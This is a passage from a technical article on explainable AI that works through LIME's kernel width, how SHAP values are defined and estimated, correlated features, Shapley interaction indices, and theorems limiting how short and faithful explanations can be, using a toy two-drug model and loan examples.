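| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

At a = 0.1, the explanation is a fairly good guide to withdrawing one drug but a very bad guide to withdrawing both. A doctor who added the two coefficients would expect a recovery that doesn't happen. R² doesn't reveal this error, because the variant that the linear model predicts badly has a weight of only 0.01. At a = 1, both coefficients are zero, which makes it look as if neither drug matters.

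The patient and the model are the same in every row. The explanation differs only because of a setting that its reader seldom sees.

### Choosing the kernel width

By default, LIME's Python code for tabular data sets σ to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With two columns, σ is 1.06, so a is 0.41 and each coefficient is 0.42. The R package lime uses the square root of the 2016 paper's kernel, which raises a to 0.64 and lowers each coefficient to 0.22 at the same σ.

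This default is wide. If each changed feature adds 1 to D², a variant that shares no feature value with the original still gets a weight of 0.17 under the paper's kernel, regardless of the number of columns. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) objects that such an explanation isn't truly local.

Researchers also use much narrower kernels. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1, 200 variants per case and a ridge penalty, which shrinks large coefficients. On the drug table, a width of 0.1 would make *a* practically zero and the unpenalised coefficients practically 1. With any ordinary ridge penalty, the coefficients would instead fall almost to zero, because the changed variants would have too little weight to offset the penalty.

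There is no agreed way to choose the width σ. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width where the model is highly non-linear, but notes that a user who doesn't know the model's shape can hardly tell what width is reasonable. To show how sensitive the coefficients are to the width, *Regional Explanations* (2026) trained a random forest on 800 of 1,000 German credit records and computed LIME coefficients for the other 200 at two widths. It argues that nobody knows a feature's true local importance in a real application, so users have nothing to check their choice of width against.

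Some variants of LIME choose the width automatically. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of these variants, describes OptiLIME, which balances how well the linear model fits against how much the explanation changes between runs. This makes the choice systematic, but the developer still has to decide how much fit to give up for stability. Another solution is to replace the linear model with a more flexible one. HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, reduced the average error of the local fit by 64.8% compared with LIME. A more flexible surrogate follows the original model more closely, but it gives the reader more to understand than one coefficient per feature.

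### How SHAP works

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, avoids having to choose a kernel width by adapting a method for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for cases where each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. SHAP uses it to divide a model's prediction among the features.

The method needs a value function v(S), which is the expected output of the model when only the features in the set S are known. With no features known, v is the average prediction. With all of them known, it is the model's prediction for the case. The attribution for feature i is

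φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. An equivalent procedure is to reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output changes when feature i appears, and average that change over every possible order.

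In any one order, the changes lead from the average prediction to the actual one. Their averages therefore satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ<sub>M</sub> = prediction − average prediction

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy it along with two other properties: missing features get zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes the value function v as given, so it doesn't show how to define v.

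### SHAP on the two-drug table

The average prediction is 0.5, and the prediction for the patient on both drugs is 0. Knowing only that the patient takes one of the drugs doesn't change the expected prediction, because half of the patients on that drug recover.

| Order | Nothing known | One drug known | Both known | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
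| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each drug's attribution is the average of its two changes, −0.25, and the attributions sum to −0.5, as they should. A doctor who mistook them for the drugs' effects would withdraw both drugs, but the patient still wouldn't recover.

For a patient on neither drug, "not taking A" and "not taking B" also get −0.25 each, which suggests giving both drugs. For a patient on exactly one drug, both features get +0.25. On this table, each attribution is always half the difference between the prediction and 0.5. Anyone who knows the prediction can calculate the attributions without knowing the rule, so they add no information about how the drugs act.

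It's possible to see where the useful information goes. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that a SHAP value, in the version that averages absent features independently, is the average of many comparisons, each with a single background case. For the patient on both drugs, these are:

| Background patient | Attribution for A | Attribution for B |
|---|---|---|
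| neither drug | 0 | 0 |
| only A | 0 | −1 |
| only B | −1 | 0 |
| both drugs | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The comparison with a patient on A alone gives a correct and useful answer, which is that adding B prevents recovery. Averaging hides it.

SHAP values also depend on which patients are in the background data. Suppose that in another hospital 45% of patients take both drugs, 45% take neither, and 5% take each drug alone, so the average prediction is 0.1. For a patient on both drugs, the two attributions must be equal and sum to −0.1, so each is −0.05, a fifth of its earlier size. Yet withdrawing one drug would change the prediction from 0 to 1 in both hospitals.

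### How software estimates SHAP values

The formula needs v for every set of features, and 20 features already have more than a million sets. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values by evaluating a sample of the sets and fitting a weighted linear model to the results, as LIME does. A set S has weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to match both the average prediction and the actual one. With ten features, sets of one or nine features each have a weight of 0.1, about 70 times that of a set of five. LIME's kernel, by contrast, gives the least weight to variants that keep few of the original features. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are heuristic and don't in general produce Shapley values.

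*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) explains how TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. At a split on a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch the case would take. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went down each. Doing this separately for every set of known features would take a number of steps proportional to T·L·M·2<sup>M</sup>, for M features and T trees with up to L end points each. TreeSHAP instead passes through each tree once, recording what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each end point. This takes a number of steps proportional to T·L·D², where D is the maximum depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 end points, a depth of 6 and 30 features, that is about 2.3 million steps instead of two quadrillion.

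Newer estimators mostly give better approximations of the same Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the general strategy as fitting a structured surrogate model whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression, which makes the estimates more accurate. It also explains that the existing technique of sampling each set of features together with its complement works because it is equivalent to adding all the pair terms. These estimators would not change the result on the drug table, where the exact values are already known.

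Software settings can change the result. The current documentation for the SHAP library describes two modes for trees. One replaces unknown features with values from background data that the user supplies, and the other uses the branch counts. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, SHAP has by default used background data if the user provides any and branch counts otherwise. Two analysts can therefore run the same command on the same model and get different attributions. Another library, shapiq, uses branch counts by default. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the May 2026 version logs a message when it uses only a sample of the background data.

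Another setting determines the scale of the attributions. For many boosted-tree classifiers, the library computes attributions for the logarithm of the odds unless the user selects probabilities. An attribution of 0.69 then means that the feature doubles the odds, which could raise a probability from 1% to about 2% or from 50% to 67%.

### Correlated features

SHAP has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, since most models can't make a prediction with a blank. There are two common definitions of the value function:

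interventional: v(S) = average of f(x<sub>S</sub>, X<sub>rest</sub>), with X<sub>rest</sub> drawn from all cases

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over cases where X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>

The interventional version keeps the known values and fills in the others from cases chosen without regard to those values. The conditional version fills in the others only from cases that share the known values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions agree when the features are independent, as they are in the original drug table. The definitions usually differ when the features are correlated.

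Interventional averaging then produces cases that could not exist. To explain a prediction for a one-room flat, it might combine one room with the floor area of a mansion. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give an example in which a model's third feature is the product of its first two. Replacing the third while keeping the first two almost always breaks that relationship. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's output for them is arbitrary, but it still affects the explanation.

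Conditional averaging avoids impossible cases but can credit features that the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, prove this with a model whose output is its first feature. The second feature always has the same value as the first, and both are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to the first feature and nothing to the second. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each, because learning either value reveals the output.

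The conditional version is also sensitive to redundant columns. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when features A and B are both present, and each occurs independently in half of all cases. When both are present, conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.375. Adding a column C that exactly copies B changes the values to 0.417 for A and 0.167 each for B and C, by the formulas in Kumar and colleagues. The model's predictions haven't changed, but A now looks two and a half times as important as B. If B were a protected characteristic such as race and C a perfect proxy for it, an auditor's result would depend on whether the analyst had included C.

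Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but computed it by assuming that features are independent, which in practice gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is the right definition. They say that an explanation should describe what happens when someone changes the program's inputs, and that changing one input doesn't change the others. TreeSHAP approximates the conditional version with branch counts, but this method can't credit a feature that appears in none of the trees.

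"Interventional" here means changing the model's inputs, not treating the patient. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) reserves the term for a third version, which uses causal knowledge to work out how changing one feature in the world would affect the others. If a drug raises blood pressure, this version would raise the blood pressure input when it adds the drug. It answers a more practical question, but it requires causal assumptions that have to come from outside the model.

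Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit because the model did not use it, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with the model's inputs. The conditional result misdescribes how the model calculated its predictions, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses other features as a stand-in for a sensitive one.

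Chen and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks. In one, they ranked the features of loan applicants by SHAP value and set the highest-ranked ones to their averages. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is close to true by definition, since the interventional value in a linear model is

φ<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub> · (x<sub>i</sub> − average of x<sub>i</sub>)

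where w<sub>i</sub> is the feature's weight. This is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

The other task used activity measurements for 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, so they knew which genes mattered. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the linear model had used some genes and left out others that carried much the same information. A different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, reduced this problem without conditional SHAP. A biologist may therefore get better results by changing the model than by changing the explanation method.

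### What the attributions answer

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report. The assumptions matter because each method gives a correct answer to a narrow question, while readers tend to have a different question in mind. For the patient on both drugs:

| Question | How to answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
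| Which linear model best fits the outputs near this patient, if a = 0.5? | LIME | +0.33 for withdrawing each drug |
| How much does each feature account for the difference from the average prediction, averaged over all orders? | SHAP | −0.25 for each drug |
| What would the model predict without drug A? | run the model again | 1 |
| What would it predict without either drug? | run the model again | 0 |

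The last two questions are the ones a doctor is likely to ask, and neither needs an attribution.

Interventional SHAP reliably gives zero to a feature that the model ignores, but it can also give zero to a feature that the model uses. In the comparison with an untreated patient, both drugs got zero, although the model's output depends entirely on them. Conditional SHAP measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn against using conditional methods as a substitute for unconditional ones, because conditional methods mix together the effects of correlated features.

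Even an attribution that describes the model correctly can mislead a reader who wants to learn about the data. A suppressor variable is unrelated to the outcome by itself, but helps a model cancel out noise in another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give such variables non-zero importance. The model does use them, so the non-zero importance is a mistake only if the reader takes it to mean that the variable itself is related to the outcome.

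Interventional SHAP loses very little information about a GAM with no pair terms. On the scale where the curves add up, each attribution is the height of the feature's curve for that case minus the curve's average height. Each explanation therefore shows one point on each curve, and an analyst could recover the curves by explaining enough cases. In a model with interactions, the attribution for one feature also includes part of its joint effects with others. Molnar and colleagues point out that neither LIME nor Shapley values separate these from the feature's own effect.

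The problem is milder in the earlier house-price example with an interaction than in the drug example. If the four kinds of house are equally common, the average price is 250,000. A large house in a good location costs 400,000, and SHAP attributes 87,500 of the difference to its size and 62,500 to its location. Both numbers have the right sign, but they don't show that a large size adds 100,000 to the price in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one.

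### Shapley interaction indices

Interaction indices add separate numbers for groups of features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, which divide a prediction among single features and pairs. In a model with only two features, the interaction is

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither known)

For the patient on both drugs, this is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. SHAP reports the results as a square table, with each feature's own effect on the diagonal and half of the interaction on either side of it:

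| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0 | −0.25 |
| Drug B | −0.25 | 0 |

Each row sums to the ordinary SHAP value. The table correctly shows that neither drug has an effect of its own here and that the whole difference from the average comes from the combination. A doctor reading the table would know not to treat the two −0.25s as separate effects. For the large house in a good location, the same calculation assigns 75,000 to size, 50,000 to location and 25,000 to the interaction.

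The table still doesn't show the rule, because a patient on neither drug gets exactly the same table. To learn what to change, the doctor would also need to see a patient on a single drug or run the model again.

SHAP interaction values have no term for three features acting together, so they spread that effect over single features and pairs. In the earlier example, patients recover if they take an odd number of three drugs. For a patient on all three, the model predicts 1, while the average prediction is 0.5. Knowing about only one or two of the drugs doesn't change the expected prediction from 0.5, yet the SHAP interaction values are −0.083 for each drug and 0.25 for each pair.

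Other indices spread it differently. *InstaSHAP* (2025) traces the first index to 1999, when its inventors gave up the requirement that the numbers sum to the prediction, which later indices restored in different ways. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the Shapley–Taylor index assigns all the larger interactions to the largest groups it reports. For the three drugs, it would give 0 to each drug and 0.167 to each pair.

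Faithful Shapley Interactions are the numbers that best reproduce v under a weighted least-squares fit. *TT-FSI* (2026), which offers a faster way to compute them, notes that they reproduce v exactly if the model has no interactions larger than the groups reported. Here the model has a three-drug interaction, so single drugs and pairs can't reproduce v exactly, and the best fit again gives −0.083 and 0.25. If an analyst includes groups of three, all these indices assign the full 0.5 to the three drugs together and nothing to any smaller group.

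Computing time rises quickly when larger groups of features are included. Lundberg and colleagues worked with a kidney-disease dataset of 333 features, which has 55,278 pairs and about 6.1 million groups of three. They estimated that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to produce precise ordinary SHAP values for their experiments, and more than three years to produce interaction values. Exact algorithms for trees avoid most of that computation. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extended them to groups of any size.

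A faster algorithm doesn't make the output shorter. Ten features have 10 ordinary attributions, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and someone has to decide which to show. *Beyond TreeSHAP* calls for user studies on whether seeing the interactions helps people understand a prediction.

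## Can a short explanation of a complex model be faithful?

For the two-drug model, the rule "the patient recovers on exactly one drug" is short and completely faithful. For more complicated models, researchers have proved limits on what short explanations can do.

Intuitively, these limits arise because explaining a model resembles compressing it. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, calls explanations of individual predictions "a form of lossy compression", meaning they discard detail that nobody can recover from the explanation alone. People can absorb only so much information, so explanations of the same form must leave out more as models grow.

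Sarkar measures a model's size by its number of parameters, but a large model can behave simply. Suppose a developer trains a billion-parameter network until it reproduces the two-drug table. The one-line rule still gives all of the network's predictions, although it leaves out how the network calculates them. To prove a limit on faithful explanations, researchers need a measure of how complicated a model's behaviour is, whatever its size.

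### Kolmogorov complexity and the complexity gap

The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity:

K(f) = length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f(x) for every input x

Suppose a model predicts that a patient will recover if they take an odd number of 30 drugs. A table of its predictions has 2³⁰ rows, about a billion, but a one-line program can produce them all, so K is small. If someone instead filled in the table by tossing a coin for each row, almost certainly no program much shorter than the table could produce it. There are fewer than 2<sup>k+1</sup> programs of at most k bits, so fewer than one in a thousand possible tables can be produced by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the table.

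The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No algorithm can calculate K for every function. A developer who has a program for a model knows that K is at most that program's length, but usually can't tell whether a shorter program exists.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates the model f. This definition fits surrogate models better than feature attributions. The paper's complexity gap theorem is that if g's Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input.

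To prove the theorem, suppose g and f gave the same output for every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be greater than K(g). That contradicts the assumption that g is simpler. The argument works even without the constant. It follows almost directly from the definition of K and uses no facts about neural networks, data or people.

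It also guarantees only a small amount of error. Suppose the 30-drug model follows the odd-number rule except for 1,000 randomly chosen combinations, where it predicts the opposite. A complete description has to identify the exceptions, which will almost certainly take about 21,000 bits. The odd-number rule is therefore far simpler than the model, yet it is wrong for fewer than one combination in a million. A doctor needs to know whether patients ever take those combinations, which K does not measure.

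Short explanations do much worse on random functions. Rao states that, for nearly all tables that assign yes or no to each input, any explanation up to almost the length of the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation could copy 60% of the rows, answer "no" for the rest, and be wrong on only about 20%. The paper's argument works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, which is still far more than anyone could read if the table has a billion rows. But a trained model that predicts new cases well is unlikely to resemble a random table, because the known rows of a random table don't help predict the others.

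An explanation can be much shorter if it has to cover only some inputs. In the balanced decision tree with 4,096 end points, the twelve questions that lead to one end point are a completely faithful explanation for every case that reaches it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes methods like LIME as resting on the premise that an explanation of a single prediction can be both simple and faithful near that case.

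Rao tries to measure the saving for functions whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Such a function can be described everywhere to within an error of δ by dividing the input space into a grid and recording one value per cell. If L is 1, δ is 0.1 and every feature runs from 0 to 1, two features need 64 cells and ten features need about a trillion. Many functions, including linear ones, can be described far more briefly.

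For a neighbourhood of radius r around one case, the paper gives a description length that grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ. The proof is sound when r is at most δ/L (0.1 in this example), because the output can't change by more than δ within that distance and the explanation can simply repeat the prediction. Such an explanation tells the reader almost nothing new. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof splits the space into small regions but doesn't count the bits needed to store a value for each one, so it doesn't show that a short explanation exists.

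### Performance, length and complete faithfulness

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that also takes account of how well the AI performs. It applies to systems that assign probabilities to possible outputs, as language models do. For an input x and an output y,

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI assigns to y, and ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits. The first term, the log-perplexity, is small when the AI gives the correct output a high probability. C(y|x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output. The same inequality holds for averages over inputs and outputs.

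The explanation has to be completely faithful, which means that a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output for x, to any precision. The proof turns such an explanation into a program for y:

1. The program uses the explanation to calculate the AI's probability for each output.
2. From these probabilities, a standard method called Shannon–Fano–Elias coding builds a code word for each output. The code word for y has about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits.
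3. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces y from x.
4. By definition, no such program is shorter than C(y|x).

The logarithmic term and the constant cover the cost of joining the parts.

Four conditions therefore can't all hold: the correct outputs are complex even given the inputs, the AI performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short. Shortness is a proxy for interpretability here, because nobody can understand a text too long to read. For example, a model's own parameters are a completely faithful explanation, but a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even at four bits each. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year.

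Three tasks with outputs of a million bits show when the inequality requires a long explanation. The figures are approximate.

| Correct output | Complexity of the output | Lowest possible log-perplexity | Shortest explanation the inequality allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million new coin tosses each time | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | very short |
| The same million random bits each time | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
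| The first million binary digits of π | very small | 0 | very short |

With new coin tosses, the best possible AI gives every sequence the same probability. Its log-perplexity alone meets the bound, and "every bit is a fair coin toss" is a completely faithful explanation. Complex outputs therefore don't always require long explanations. Suzuki and Wang note in an appendix that the inequality would imply nothing about the length of explanations if it used entropy, the average log-perplexity of the best possible model, instead of complexity.

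Their Proposition 7 covers the second row, where the output is always the same but has no short description. The entropy is zero, so an AI can predict the output perfectly, but a completely faithful explanation has to contain the whole sequence. The theorem matters most for AI systems like this one, which have learned a lot of predictable detail that nobody can summarise.

The theorem allows a single short output to have a short explanation. A program can always produce y by storing it, so C(y|x), and with it the minimum length the theorem sets for an explanation, can't be much greater than the length of y. For one yes-or-no decision about a loan, that minimum is too small to matter. It can be large when the same explanation has to cover many outputs. Suppose an AI answers a million factual questions correctly and with near certainty, and the shortest program that could produce the answers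 from the questions is 20 million bits long. If we treat the whole list of questions as one input, a completely faithful explanation also needs about 20 million bits, or nearly 3 million characters of plain text.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Their conclusion depends on real tasks being complex by their definition, and nobody can calculate that complexity. They point out that computers generated text poorly until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program can generate text well. This is a plausible empirical hypothesis, but the proof doesn't establish it. The theorem also covers only complete faithfulness. It doesn't cover an explanation that gives every probability to within one percentage point, which would be good enough for most purposes.

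### Attributions and changes to one feature

Users often need to answer one specific question, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan application or whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can answer such questions about how the output changes when one feature changes.

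Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, along a straight line from a reference input to the case being explained.

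For a model with a single feature, completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose three models predict the probability of loan approval from five equally common income levels, and the applicant is at level 3.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
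| P | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Q | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| R | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Moving up one income level helps the applicant under model P and hurts them under model Q, but the attribution is the same for both models. Models P and R behave identically from level 2 to level 4, but their attributions have opposite signs because the models differ at incomes the applicant isn't considering.

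The theorem extends this to models with many features. A user wants to choose between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises or that it falls as a feature increases within some distance of its current value. Any rule for choosing has a specificity, the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and a sensitivity, the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take each of these for the model on which the rule does worst. If the rule uses only complete and linear attributions, then

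specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so in the worst case no rule does better than guessing.

The proof requires some background data outside the distance in question. It also requires a class of models that can match either hypothesis near the case and vary freely elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. Changing such a model further away shifts the average without affecting its behaviour near the case, so the class contains a model for every combination of nearby behaviour and attribution. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same attribution, as P and Q do. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because their slope is the same everywhere.

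Bilodeau and colleagues also show that attributions can often mislead for very simple models. For the curve ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and background inputs split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for about 31% of draws. They state that this happens for at least 25% of draws across a family of such curves, but they omit a condition on the average background input. If all the background inputs were 0.8, the signs would differ for only about 2% of draws.

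The gradient correctly describes how a model responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature, because it depends only on the model's behavior immediately around the case being explained. How small the change must be depends on the model. Complete and linear methods can fail even for such small changes, because distant background data still affect them.

The researchers then tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the sign and size of the attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and the size alone to judge whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets,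 but no method did much better than guessing on images.

SHAP failed partly because of how the test used the signs. SHAP compares a feature's value with its average, so even in a linear model where a higher income always helps, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative attribution for income. A user who read this as advice to reduce income would be wrong about roughly half of all applicants. The theorem covers every way of using the attributions, while the experiments cover only these simple rules. But people do use such rules. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

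Their alternative is to run the model on many changed inputs. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and a user wants to detect a change in output of at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ. With n random evaluations, the test never raises a false alarm, and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))<sup>n</sup>

If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five evaluations are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. Testing ten features that can change together takes about 20,000 evaluations for a sensitivity above 90%. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best for narrow questions.

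### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from a more general question: what can someone who sees an explanation conclude about the model's other predictions? The reader begins with some background knowledge, represented by a class of functions that the model could be, such as all decision trees. The prediction for a case x₀ narrows this class, and the explanation may narrow it further:

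F<sub>predict</sub> = functions in the class that give x₀ the same prediction as the model

F<sub>explain</sub> = functions in F<sub>predict</sub> for which the explanation of x₀ is also valid

The explanation is informative if it has a positive probability of ruling out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other cases. It rules out a pattern if a function in F<sub>predict</sub> can produce that pattern but no function in F<sub>explain</sub> can. "The model predicted 0.7 because its output was 0.7" is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because every pattern that was possible before the explanation is still possible afterwards.

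By this definition, SHAP is informative about the two-drug model if the reader knows that the output is always 0 or 1 and that the four treatment groups are equally common. Once the reader also knows that the output for a patient on both drugs is 0, there are eight ways to fill in the other three outputs. Each of these eight tables gives that patient a different pair of SHAP values, and only the true table gives −0.25 for both drugs. The SHAP values therefore distinguish the true table from the others, but they only repeat the prediction for someone comparing patients within that table.

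In practice, a doctor would have to solve equations to find the rule, and even that wouldn't be enough if the outputs could be any probability from 0 to 1. The doctor could work out from the attributions that the two single-drug groups have the same recovery probability, somewhere between 0.5 and 1, but the probability for patients on neither drug could be anything from 0 to 1. The explanation would still be informative, but the doctor couldn't use it to decide whether to withdraw both drugs.

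Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP can become completely uninformative for a richer class of models, decision trees of unlimited depth, when the features are continuous. The SHAP values for an input x₀ depend only on the average prediction and on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If age and income are continuous, a random sample almost never contains anyone with exactly the same age or income as x₀. A deep tree can therefore put a tiny box around each sampled case and give it any prediction without changing the outputs that determine the SHAP values. Adjusting the tree's outputs in the remaining space then restores the average, so the same SHAP values are compatible with every pattern of predictions on the sample.

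The same holds for GAMs whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. An analyst can recover a GAM's curves from enough SHAP explanations, but only by assuming that the curves don't jump between the explained points. Günther and colleagues also prove that if the curves can jump anywhere, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative.

Limiting the tree's depth changes the result. A tree with at most K questions in a row has at most 2<sup>K</sup> end points, so it can give at most 2<sup>K</sup> different predictions. A large enough sample of different predictions uses all the end points, leaving none spare to match the SHAP values. The explanation then rules out some patterns that were possible before.

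The paper proves similar results for gradient, anchor and counterfactual explanations. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 50,000 and no missed payments", together with its precision, which is the share of cases matching the rule that the model puts in the same class as x₀. A counterfactual is an input that the model puts in a different class from x₀.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
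|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions whose gradients have a limited size and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | trees of unlimited depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | trees of unlimited depth, if precision is between 0% and 100% | trees of limited depth, or any tree if precision is 100% |
| Counterfactual | trees of unlimited depth and all continuous functions, if a nearer one may exist | trees of limited depth, or all of these functions if it is the nearest |

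If the reader knows only that a function is differentiable, its gradient at x₀ is uninformative, because the function can have any slope there and then bend away immediately. Even a straight line with tiny wiggles can have an arbitrary gradient at one point. If the reader also knows that the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, a slope of s keeps its sign for a distance of at least |s|/β. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and β is 2, increasing the feature by up to 0.25 raises the output.

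A counterfactual is much more useful if it is the nearest one, because the model then puts every closer input in the same class as x₀. Practical software searches for a close counterfactual but usually doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest. Without that guarantee, a rejected applicant who learns that an income of 60,000 would have led to approval can't be sure that 59,000 wouldn't have been enough.

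The result for anchors shows how strict the definition is. If a rule has a precision of 99%, a new case drawn at random from those that match it has a 99% chance of getting the same class as x₀, however complicated the model is. Most people would find that informative, but the formal definition counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. The rule is formally uninformative because all the sampled cases could belong to the other 1%, however unlikely that is. For sets of several explanations, Günther and colleagues leave a version of the definition based on high probability to future research.

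### What the theorems leave open

The results on attributions and informativeness allow the model to be any function in a large class, but training doesn't pick functions arbitrarily. Two networks can have the same attribution and opposite slopes, but this doesn't show how often training produces such pairs. If trained models usually change smoothly around realistic cases, explanations may be much more reliable than the worst case suggests. The tests by Bilodeau and colleagues are evidence against assuming this, at least when people use the sign or size of a SHAP value to judge the effect of a change.

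The distinction between limited and unlimited depth doesn't settle whether an explanation of a particular model is useful either, because every real model has limited depth. A developer could rewrite 1,000 boosted trees of depth 6 as one tree of depth at most 6,000 by applying their splits one after another. SHAP is informative for trees of that depth, but the proof relies on samples of around 2<sup>6000</sup> cases, more than anyone could collect. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and leave open how much information an explanation carries.

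A developer can make an explanation more useful by also reporting a limit on the model's behaviour, such as the greatest rate at which its output can change. For a large network, a limit tight enough to help may be hard to prove. The developer can instead impose a limit during training. This may reduce accuracy, but on noisy data a simpler model can predict about as well as a complex one.

Without such a limit, the developer can test an explanation by using it to predict the model's outputs for new cases and then running the model on them. If the explanation gets 990 out of 1,000 random cases right, it probably works for most similar cases. The test can't rule out a rare group for which the explanation is always wrong, so the developer has to test important groups separately.

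## Do explanation methods agree with each other and with the model?

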